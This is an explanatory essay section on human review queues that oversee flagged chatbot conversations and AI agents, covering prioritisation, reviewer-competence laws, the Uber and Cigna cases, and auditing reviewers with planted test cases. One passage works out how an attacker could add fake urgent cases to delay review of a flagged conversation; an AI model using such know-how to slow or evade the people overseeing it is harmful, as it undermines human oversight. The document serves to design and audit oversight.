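If software ranks posts by the number of complaints, 500 people acting together can push a harmless post above a real threat that only one person has reported. Such mass reporting may lead a hurried reviewer to remove the harmless post, and even if she leaves it up, the threat has waited longer. The Oversight Board noted that extra review like cross-check could protect people from these campaigns, and Meta lists reducing removals based on false reports as one of its aims.

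Counting complaints is a poor way to measure urgency, because 500 people who follow the same link to complain provide little more information than one. A platform can group complaints about the same post into one case and give more weight to people whose earlier complaints proved correct. It can also be cautious about a sudden burst of complaints from connected accounts. These measures may discount genuine complaints, because a post that many strangers independently find alarming may also produce a sudden burst.

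Individuals can exaggerate as well. Users who appeal against a ban may learn that mentioning a medical emergency gets a faster reply, and employees may mark their own requests as critical. In the example, if one person an hour claims urgency, that person waits ten minutes and the others wait 60, a difference of 50 minutes. If four people an hour claim it, the difference grows to 125 minutes, so exaggeration by some gives everyone else a stronger reason to exaggerate. If all five do, they all wait 50 minutes, including the one whose case really is urgent.

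An attacker may want to delay someone else's case instead of speeding up their own. Suppose a queue gets one real priority case an hour, and an attacker adds one fake urgent case every two hours. Priority cases would wait 12 minutes instead of 10, which nobody is likely to notice, but ordinary cases would wait about 147 minutes instead of 60. An attacker whose own conversation had a middling score would delay its review by almost an hour and a half, without having to tire the reviewer.

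Organisations often respond by keeping the criteria for priority secret. As with OpenAI's referral threshold, secrecy makes sense for the exact details but less for the broad rules, because people with contacts inside the organisation will learn those anyway. Penalising false claims is often more effective. The Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. An organisation could also let each team mark only a fixed number of requests as urgent each month, which gives teams a reason to save the label for when they need it.

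### Logged reasons, age limits and caps

When a reviewer skips a case, the software can prompt her to choose a reason from a short list, such as "same user as my last case" or "needs a Portuguese speaker". Zipkin reports that Ibanez and colleagues suggest that workers note when they leave the assigned order and why they think it helps, so that managers can test the idea. If reviewers who group cases by user are faster and just as accurate, the software should start grouping them, so that reviewers get the benefit of repetition without having to look for similar cases themselves.

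A log of skipped cases can miss those that a reviewer simply never opens. Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists* distinguishes radiologists who search the worklist for scans they like from those who passively leave a scan unopened. To detect the passive kind, the software should also record how long a case was available to each reviewer. When the organisation grants priority, the log should record who approved it, why and when it expires. Most of Meta's cross-check labels now expire after a year, but those for governments and civic figures have no default expiry date.

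Age limits protect low-ranked cases. A queue can add points for waiting. If a case gains one point every ten minutes, one that starts with 3 points will draw level with a new 8-point case after 50 minutes. A queue can also widen the group of people who can take the case. Radiology Today describes software that first offers a scan to the most suitable radiologist on duty. If that person can't read it in time, the software offers it to more specialists and eventually to every qualified radiologist who is logged on. An oversight queue that copies this should also offer cases only to qualified reviewers, because a case passed from a chemist to an unqualified generalist could meet its deadline without a competent review.

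The time limit has to suit the queue. Even in order of arrival, about 31% of the cases in the example would wait more than an hour. If they all moved to the front at that point, the queue would largely return to order of arrival, and urgent cases would lose their advantage. Only about 1.5% would wait more than four hours, so a four-hour limit would bring forgotten cases forward without disturbing the rest. Quiroga suggests a gentler version for radiology. When expedited scans are close to their deadlines, the software would hide the well-paid routine scans that tempt reviewers away from them, but reviewers could still choose among the remaining scans.

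A cap limits how much of the reviewers' time priority cases can take. If the reviewer in the example gave priority to only one case an hour, the other four would wait an hour on average, however many people claimed their cases were urgent. If two cases in the same hour are truly dangerous, the second should not go to the back of the queue. Reaching the cap should therefore alert a manager, who can call in another reviewer or withdraw priority from a less important case. The Oversight Board warned Meta against another response, shortening the backlog by having the algorithm select fewer posts for review.

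## What do laws require of human reviewers?

Organisations mostly decide who reviews an escalated case, but laws limit that choice in a few areas. Some laws require only that a person take part in the decision, others that the person be trained, and a few that the person be qualified for that kind of decision. The clearest rules on matching a reviewer's expertise to the case come from American health insurance.

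| Law | Decisions covered | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone | A human; official guidance adds authority and competence |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users' complaints about moderation | Appropriately qualified staff, as supervisors |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (not yet applicable) | Use of high-risk AI systems | People with the necessary competence, training and authority |
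| US federal claims rules | Appeals against medical denials by employers' health plans | A health professional with training and experience in the relevant field, as an adviser |
| US Medicare Advantage rules | Medical denials by private Medicare plans | A health professional with expertise appropriate to the treatment |
| California's SB 1120 | Medical denials by health insurers | A licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues |

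### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

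The deployer has to work out what "necessary" means, because the Act sets no minimum hours of training and no test of whether training is enough. An employer might choose a personnel manager who has taken a two-hour course on the software. She can overrule it, but she may not know that it marks down applicants with career gaps. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough either, since errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions worsened physicians' reasoning even after a 20-hour course on AI.

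The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. But both reviewers compare the same two faces, so a close lookalike could easily fool them both, and the rate could be much nearer 10%.

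EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could get someone arrested or turned away. Article 12 requires these systems to log who verified each match. The log doesn't have to include the verifiers' qualifications, so an investigator would also need the deployer's training records.

None of these duties applies in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Articles 12, 14 and 26 are in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the new dates cover those sections. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment and biometric identification now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European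 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The start was delayed partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The same amendment weakened a general duty that already applies to companies. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", and now requires them to take measures to support its development. A company could probably comply by offering a course, even if its reviewers learned little from it.

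The EU AI Act's oversight rules may not cover the people who read flagged chatbot conversations. Screening conversations for dangerous users isn't clearly one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so a company like OpenAI might have no duty under Article 26 to show that its reviewers are competent.

### When is human involvement "meaningful"?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The article doesn't mention competence, but under European regulators' guidance, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than symbolic (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). The Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance adds that human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including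 those the algorithm left out (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*).

According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), the GDPR tests whether a human took part in a decision, while the AI Act tests whether human oversight is effective. A clerk who signs every decision without reading it takes part but provides no effective oversight. A supervisor who watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong might protect people better, but most decisions would still be automated. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company could therefore meet its duties under the AI Act while still making what the GDPR considers automated decisions.

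British law also uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement", but leaves it vague. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers systems that send people only the cases where the software's prediction is uncertain. Those cases may get careful human judgment while confident predictions get cursory approval, and the law doesn't make clear whether cursory approval counts as meaningful involvement. The same question applies to every case that software doesn't escalate to an oversight queue.

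### What Uber told the court about its reviewers

Uber's dispute with its drivers shows how a court might test a company's claims about its reviewers. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud sued in Amsterdam, arguing that software had made the decision. Uber replied that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal, using internal protocols and the team's knowledge and experience, and that two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam district court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

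The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023. Uber again described a two-stage process, in which software applied dozens of rules and two employees then made the final decision. Its protocols required the employees to examine facts beyond the software's findings. But according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not show how the employees had influenced the decisions on three of the four drivers, or that anyone had contacted those three to hear their side.

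The court also noted that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The court could not point to any cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It concluded that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act".

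The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement sufficiently plausible.

The court found too little evidence that Uber's reviewers had done anything that mattered. It did not find them incompetent, and their unknown qualifications were only part of the problem, so the ruling doesn't establish which qualifications would have been enough. Interviewing a driver is also better evidence that a reviewer took part than that she was competent, since she could talk to him for an hour and still misread his location data.

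Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", which it said included meaningful human review. It pointed out that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

The related rulings on Ola, another ride-hailing company, contain less about reviewers. In 2021 the district court found that Ola had used an entirely automated system to deduct money from a driver's earnings, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. In 2023 the appeal court ordered Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions about work and fares. Ola argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court considered a complete refusal disproportionate.

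Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If a company can show that a human took part, it may owe the driver less information about the algorithm. The driver would then find it harder to tell whether the reviewer understood the algorithm's output or simply accepted it. The fourth driver was in this position because his request for information about the decision also failed.

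### A large fine for having no reviewer

Courts and regulators have enforced Article 22 against Uber more than once. In October 2023, a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

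The Uber case concerned decisions made without human reviewers, so it didn't test reviewers' competence. The regulator found that software, with no human involvement, had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and had temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

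The case also complicates the use of safe defaults. An AI company with no chemist on duty at the weekend might automatically suspend a suspicious account until Monday. If the user depends on the account for work, as Uber's drivers did, the suspension could itself be a significant decision that requires human involvement. Pausing a company's own AI agent is less likely to raise this problem.

### Qualified staff on online platforms

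Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. Under this wording, one qualified supervisor could oversee a large team of less qualified reviewers, or software that drafts thousands of decisions. The wording also doesn't specify whether someone who handles a complaint in Danish must read Danish.

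Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report the number of moderators they have for each language, as well as their moderators' qualifications, language expertise, training and support. The Act requires indicators of accuracy for platforms' automated tools but not for their human reviewers.

### Matching the doctor to the disease

When an American employer's health plan refuses to pay for a treatment because it considers it medically unnecessary, federal claims rules let the patient appeal. The plan must then consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in the relevant field of medicine, who can't be someone it consulted about the original denial or that person's subordinate. The patient is also entitled to learn which medical experts advised the plan. But the health professional only advises, and someone else at the plan can decide the appeal.

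Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Before a plan issues a medical denial, a physician or other health professional with expertise appropriate to the treatment must review the case. If the patient appeals, the new decision must come from a physician who has appropriate expertise and took no part in the first one. This physician need not always have the same specialty as the patient's own doctor.

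California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate "the specific clinical issues" may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. California already required people who denied care to have this competence, and SB 1120 made clear that software could not replace them.

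Suppose an insurer wants to refuse proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment, to a woman of 70 with a tumour in her eye. An orthopaedic surgeon has a medical licence but would probably fail all three tests. A general cancer specialist might well pass the two federal tests. California's wording could require more, such as knowledge of how radiation affects the eye, but a regulator or court would have to decide how narrowly to read "specific".

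Patients and regulators have some ways to enforce these rules. A patient whose employer's plan breaks the claims rules can generally go to court without finishing the plan's own appeals, and Medicare and state regulators can penalise insurers. That doesn't mean anyone routinely checks reviewers' expertise. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, Californian customers of the insurer Cigna alleged that its doctors had rejected claims in batches without opening patients' files, which Cigna disputed. If the allegation was right, matching doctors' specialties more closely to the claims would have made no difference.

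Health insurance rules require an expert only to deny treatment, because they exist to protect patients from wrongful denials. An AI company couldn't simply copy them, because the worst mistake in an oversight queue is often to dismiss a dangerous case. A rule against that mistake would require a chemist's approval before anyone closed a flag about a possible chemical attack. If 990 of every 1,000 such flags were false alarms, the chemists would have to approve at least 990 closures. Requiring a chemist only for account bans would take much less of the chemists' time but wouldn't prevent missed attacks.

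Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar limit. It protects a user whose account a company closes, but gives no rights to people the user might later hurt.

### Do oversight laws make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He says people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies don't fix the algorithms' mistakes. But the promise of oversight, he argues, makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to use and lets agencies and software suppliers blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong.

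Green examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, and 12 of them let people ask for a human to intervene afterwards. This helps only if the human is likely to notice what the software got wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public would then have a chance to approve or reject it.

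One reply is that some reviewers do better than Green's first step suggests. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, so a law that required the right expertise might achieve more than one that required only a person. But even experienced radiologists sometimes followed wrong suggestions, so such a law would weaken Green's objection without removing it.

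Oversight laws also give people grounds to challenge a decision. Three Uber drivers won in court because the company couldn't show that its reviewers had done meaningful work. Those weak reviews would have helped the drivers' case much less if no law had required human involvement.

Whether a law requiring human review reduces mistakes depends on what an organisation would do without it. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. Its caseworkers alone would get 1,200 wrong, and an algorithm alone would get 2,000 wrong. Reviewers who corrected a quarter of the algorithm's mistakes, and added none of their own, would leave 1,500. If the agency was going to use the algorithm anyway, the law prevents 500 mistakes. If the agency adopts the algorithm only because the promise of human review reassures its critics, the law leads to 300 more mistakes than caseworkers alone would have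 made.

Green's objection is therefore strongest where an organisation needs permission or public trust before it can automate. It is weaker for a company such as Uber, which would probably have used software to look for fraud whether or not the law required reviewers. Green's demand for evidence before deployment would help in both cases, because the evidence would show how many mistakes reviewers correct.

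### How would a company show that its reviewers are competent?

None of the laws in the table sets a maximum error rate for reviewers or requires them to pass a test on the kind of case they decide. A professional licence is the most concrete requirement, but it covers a whole profession, and no comparable licence exists for judging whether a chatbot user is planning an attack.

The laws also don't specify what a reviewer must be competent in. Uber's reviewers might have needed to understand fraud, location data, the software's typical mistakes or the driver's language. A company could document its reviewers' competence in one of these and ignore the others. The AI Act's "necessary support" might include enough time for each case, but the Act doesn't give a figure.

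*Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that outsiders can almost never prove that a human really made a decision. Proving that the human was competent is even harder, because a reviewer's chemistry degree and training certificate don't show whether she noticed an important detail in the case, such as an underground station.

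## How can an auditor tell whether the reviewer was competent for the decision?

If a log records only a name, a time and a verdict, an auditor can't tell whether a correct decision was due to competence or luck. To judge whether a reviewer was fit to decide a particular case, the auditor needs to know what that person knew, saw and could do at the time, and needs a measure of how often they are right.

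### The record each decision needs

| What the software saves | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Who decided | Whether one person made several of the wrong decisions |
| Their tested skills and training on that date | Whether they had the knowledge the case required |
| Why the case went to them, and who else was free | Whether someone better qualified could have taken it |
| The screen as they saw it, including any AI suggestion | Whether they had enough information |
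| How long they worked on the case | Whether they could have read it |
| The hours and cases they had already worked that shift | Whether overload or tiredness might explain a mistake |
| Which actions they had the power to take | Whether a correct verdict could have had any effect |

When a reviewer decides a case, the software has to save her qualifications, the monitor's label and the list of reviewers who were available, because much of this information changes later. If a generalist closes a chemistry case in May and takes a chemistry course in June, her record in July will make her look qualified for that case. An engineer may rewrite the monitor's label. The list of available reviewers is the hardest to reconstruct, and without it an auditor can't tell whether an unqualified reviewer got the case because of bad routing or a shortage of staff.

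American breast screening clinics already keep part of the record an auditor would need. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* for mammography require them to keep records of each reader's training and experience for inspectors, and to retain them for at least 24 months after the reader leaves. The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't cover reviewers' qualifications.

### What 1.2 seconds reveals

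In 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and sent the mismatches to a doctor. The doctors signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

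At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each file, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 70 people working full time for the two months. The timing is strong evidence that they didn't read the files.

The average is much weaker evidence about anything else, because it doesn't show how doctors divided their time. A doctor who examined one claim for 50 seconds and then signed a batch of 50 in ten seconds would also average about 1.2 seconds. The figure also doesn't show that the doctors were incompetent or that the denials were wrong, since the software's list might have been right about most of them.

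In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the denials, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. A few seconds might be enough to check whether a code is on a list, but the software had already done that. No doctor could judge in that time whether a particular patient needed the test. An auditor therefore has to find out which question the reviewer was supposed to answer before deciding how much time was enough.

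More time doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. Cigna refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor considered the case individually and upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor later read the same records and found the test necessary.

Review times that look reasonable in a log can also be too short. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and some of its doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group.

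Review times are more informative when an auditor compares them with the length of each case. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word conversation takes 12 minutes to read. A reviewer who closed it after 40 seconds could have read about 170 words at that speed or skimmed more, but she could not have reviewed the whole conversation carefully. A long review time doesn't confirm a careful review, because the case may have stayed open on her screen while she was at lunch.

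The lawsuit also shows how much work it takes to reconstruct a decision afterwards. Courthouse News reports that a judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is necessary. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

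### Why overall accuracy misleads

As with security alerts, dismissing everything can produce a high score. If 2% of cases are dangerous, a reviewer who does so is right 98% of the time, and a conscientious colleague can look worse:

| Reviewer | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms closed | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 0 of 200 | 9,800 of 9,800 | 98.0% |
| Reads carefully | 180 of 200 | 9,310 of 9,800 | 94.9% |

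An auditor needs to know both each reviewer's sensitivity (the share of real problems the reviewer escalates) and the share of false alarms the reviewer correctly closes, because a reviewer who escalates every case has perfect sensitivity but closes no false alarms.

Both figures have to be calculated separately for each type of case. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 of 100 dangerous cases, made up of 86 of the 90 frauds and four of the ten chemical threats. Her sensitivity is 96% for fraud but only 40% for chemical threats. An auditor who saw only the combined figure of 90% could wrongly conclude that she should stay on the chemistry rota.

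### Planted test cases: the airport's method

Calculating sensitivity requires dangerous cases with known answers, and real ones are rare. Airports solve this by having their X-ray machines add a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button if the bag looks suspicious, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added a threat image.

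*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 officers took at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bags had a planted image. To find out how many tests it takes to tell good officers from bad ones, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A common minimum is 0.7 for a first impression. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, and preferably more than 0.9.

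| Reliability | Planted images needed per officer, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 481 |

Reliability rose with the number of tests almost exactly as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula also works for shorter tests. For 20 planted images instead of 125, a ratio of 0.16, it gives a reliability of 0.27. If a company tested each reviewer on 20 planted cases, the resulting ranking would mostly reflect luck, unless the reviewers' skills differed much more than the airport officers' did.

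As the average score rose over the four years, the officers' scores bunched together near the top, which made it harder to measure differences between them. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per officer, more than any officer had seen. Scores may have risen because the officers improved or because they came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, so many stayed in use for a long time.

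The airport also paid people to carry prohibited items through security in their bags, and the officers at the X-ray screens found 79% of the items. Officers with higher planted-image scores did better on this test, with the odds of finding an item nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation in score. But officers found planted images more often than smuggled items, so an officer who finds 90% of planted images probably misses more than 10% of real threats.

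In AI oversight, the equivalent of the smuggling tests is for an employee to pose as a dangerous user and write to the chatbot. This tests the monitor and the routing software as well as the reviewer, while a planted case that goes straight into the queue tests only the reviewer. When such a test fails, the auditor needs the record of the decision to find out which part was at fault.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes testing people who approve AI agents' actions by planting known errors, or replays of past near misses, among the requests they review. Since nobody can be sure of the right answer to a replayed case, someone would first have to review it without time pressure. Comparing that review with what people catch at their normal workload would show how many mistakes reviewers miss because of their workload. The paper also proposes asking reviewers to reconstruct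 what the agents did in a finished piece of work, why they did it, and where a person could have stepped in. This is hard to pass by luck, because a reviewer who might correctly guess "reject" is unlikely to guess a whole sequence of events.

Planted test cases need their own safeguards. If a reviewer approves a planted command to delete files, the software must not run it, and a planted threat must not reach the police.

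### Tests that reviewers recognise

If reviewers can tell that a case was planted as a test, their score on it doesn't measure how well they judge real cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 planted images. They found visual flaws in 24% of the images, unrealistic situations in 26%, and at least one of the two in 34%. Some guns seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay in plain view on a tray, where a smuggler would be unlikely to put one.

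If officers catch all of the 34% that look odd and 70% of the rest, their score is:

0.34 × 100% + 0.66 × 70% = 80%

The airport would then overestimate their sensitivity by ten percentage points. Officers might also learn to look for odd edges instead of weapons.

Invented conversations may look fake because the account is a day old, the spelling is too good, or the threat is complete by the third message. Old real cases with changed names and details make better tests. A manager can check their realism by asking a few reviewers to pick the planted cases out of a mixed pile, and the tests are convincing if the reviewers do no better than chance. At British airports, the defence company QinetiQ reviews the quality of the planted images for the regulator and the transport department, but AI companies have no such outside check.

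Planting cases also changes the performance it measures. People are more likely to miss rare things, so the extra threats keep officers alert, which is one reason airports use them. The resulting score comes from reviewers who see a threat about once every 35 bags, and it might overstate how well the same people would do in a queue without planted cases.

### How many planted cases are enough?

Imagine that a reviewer catches every planted case. If her true miss rate is m, the chance of her catching all n by luck is (1 − m)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 5% needs this chance to be at most 5% when m is 0.05:

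0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

So 59 out of 59 is enough, and 58 out of 58 falls just short.

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

Catching 58 of 59 dangerous cases supports only the claim that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 8%. A reviewer who misses one case must catch the other 92 in a set of 93 to support the 5% claim. Good reviewers will also often fail the 59-case test, since someone who truly misses only 2% of dangerous cases has a 30% chance of catching all 59. A failed test therefore leaves the reviewer's competence unproven but doesn't show that she is incompetent.

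Testing a reviewer on 59 planted cases is manageable for common case types. A reviewer who handles 60 fraud cases a day would see that many in about seven weeks if they made up 3% of her work. But at the company whose five chemists share 14 cases a week, adding just one planted case a week would make up a fifteenth of the queue. At that rate, the team would take more than a year to reach 59, and each chemist would take between five and six years, by which time some would have left and the attacks would have changed. Somebody who understands chemistry would also have to write 59 convincing plots that differ enough to count as separate evidence.

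The auditor can accept a weaker claim by assessing the chemists as a team. If they catch 59 of 59 between them, the claim holds for cases assigned at random within the team, but one chemist could still be weak. Alternatively, the auditor can test the chemists outside the queue.

### Proficiency tests and minimum practice

Breast screening has the same shortage. According to *Look how far we have come*, rich countries find about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened, and judging a reader from ordinary results can take years. Britain therefore gives all its screening readers a test. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme, called PERFORMS. Twice a year it provides 60 cases with an unusually large share of difficult cancers, so a reader can see more cancers in one sitting than in months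 of normal work.

Experienced readers do better on the test than new ones, as they should if it measures competence. In Chen (2016), *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, 59 new readers correctly recalled 73% of the women who needed further checks, compared with 86% for 726 experienced readers. The organisers can also design test sets to address a particular weakness. In 2021, when too many healthy women were being called back, they offered an optional set focused on features that don't need further investigation.

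Screening readers who do better on the PERFORMS test also tend to do better in real screening, but the relationship is weak for individuals. Because they know they are being tested and that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, they may concentrate harder than usual or recall women more freely. A proficiency test therefore shows roughly what a reviewer can do, while cases planted in their normal work show what they actually do at the end of a long shift. If a reviewer does much better on the test than on the planted cases, that would suggest the queue needs attention rather than the reviewer's knowledge.

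The US Code of Federal Regulations also requires practice. A doctor must interpret 240 mammograms under supervision within six months before reading them alone, and then average 960 every two years. A doctor who falls behind must interpret more under supervision, either 240 or enough to get back to 960, whichever is fewer. Anyone who starts using a new type of mammography needs eight hours of training in it first.

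These personnel rules require a minimum number of scans but don't check whether the doctor reads them correctly. At 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, 960 mammograms contain about 8 to 14 cancers. Even a doctor who found all 14 would have shown only that her miss rate was below about 19%. Minimum volumes are useful for keeping doctors in practice, but they can't replace measuring their accuracy.

An AI company could adopt the requalification rule fairly easily. Its chemists each review about three cases a week, or about 150 a year, so it would have to add practice cases to reach the required number. It could also require training whenever a new monitor or AI model changes what reviewers see, as the mammography rules do for new equipment. Writing 60 good chemistry cases twice a year may be too expensive for one company with five chemists, but several companies could share a set, as all of Britain's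 screening readers do.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Test cases cover only the dangers that someone thought to write down. To check decisions on real cases, an auditor can have a second reviewer decide the same cases without seeing the first verdict, because a reviewer who sees "harmless, closed" may just agree.

The auditor also has to include closed cases, because second reviewers who check only escalated cases will find unnecessary escalations but no missed threats. A random sample of closed cases may contain few missed threats. If first-line reviewers close 9,800 cases and 20 of those are dangerous, a random sample of 500 will contain about one. Sampling more heavily from cases with high monitor scores finds more, but the auditor then has to adjust for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall miss rate.

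When two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't identify which. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate this in 1979. It needs several people's independent verdicts on the same cases, and works in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict as a first guess at the truth of each case.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how common danger is, how often each reviewer catches it, and how often each one escalates a harmless case.
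3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is dangerous, so that accurate reviewers' verdicts carry more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Ana, Ben and Cara, the three reviewers who each had 1,000 cases of which 100 were dangerous, can illustrate step 3. Ana caught 90% of the dangerous cases and escalated about 3% of the harmless ones. Ben's figures were 96% and 12%, and Cara's were 80% and 13%. Now all three judge the same new case. Ana and Ben call it dangerous, and Cara calls it harmless. Multiplying the chances of each verdict gives:

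if dangerous: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.0173

if harmless: 0.90 × 0.033 × 0.116 × 0.867 = 0.0030

The probability that the case is dangerous is 0.0173 / (0.0173 + 0.0030), or about 85%. In the next round, the method counts Cara's answer as 0.85 of a miss, and Ana's and Ben's answers as 0.15 of an unnecessary escalation each. If Cara alone had called the case dangerous, the probability would have been 0.3%.

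Two reviewers are too few for this method. Their verdicts on a case can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns to estimate: the share of dangerous cases and two rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Having three chemists read every case would be expensive, so a company would do it only for a sample.

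### When experts share a blind spot

The method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but chemists who took the same course and read the same guidance may make the same ones. If Ana, Ben and Cara all close a case, the calculated chance that it is dangerous is about one in 8,000. That figure is reassuring if each of them considered the case separately, but it is far too low if the attack uses a method that none of them has heard of.

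The error also inflates each reviewer's estimated sensitivity. Suppose 20 of 100 dangerous cases use the unfamiliar method, and all three reviewers dismiss those 20 but each catch 90% of the other 80. Each reviewer's true sensitivity is 72%, but the estimate is about 90% because the scoring method counts the 20 dismissed cases as harmless.

Adding reviewers with the same training would only make the false result look more reliable. The auditor needs someone with different training, such as an emergency planner or a chemist from another industry, to read some of the cases that everyone agreed to close. Planted cases help only if their author doesn't share the reviewers' blind spot, so outsiders should write some of those too. Real attacks that a company learns about later are especially useful because they include what its own experts failed to imagine.

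### Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases by chance

An auditor can also compare reviewers who take cases from the same queue whenever they are free, as the pneumonia study did with radiologists. The comparison uses the reviewers' ordinary work, so they can't recognise or prepare for a test.

The auditor should first confirm that each reviewer received a similar mix of cases, with about the same monitor scores, languages and conversation lengths. If one reviewer receives twice as many Portuguese cases as her colleagues, the routing isn't random, and the auditor has to compare reviewers within each language.

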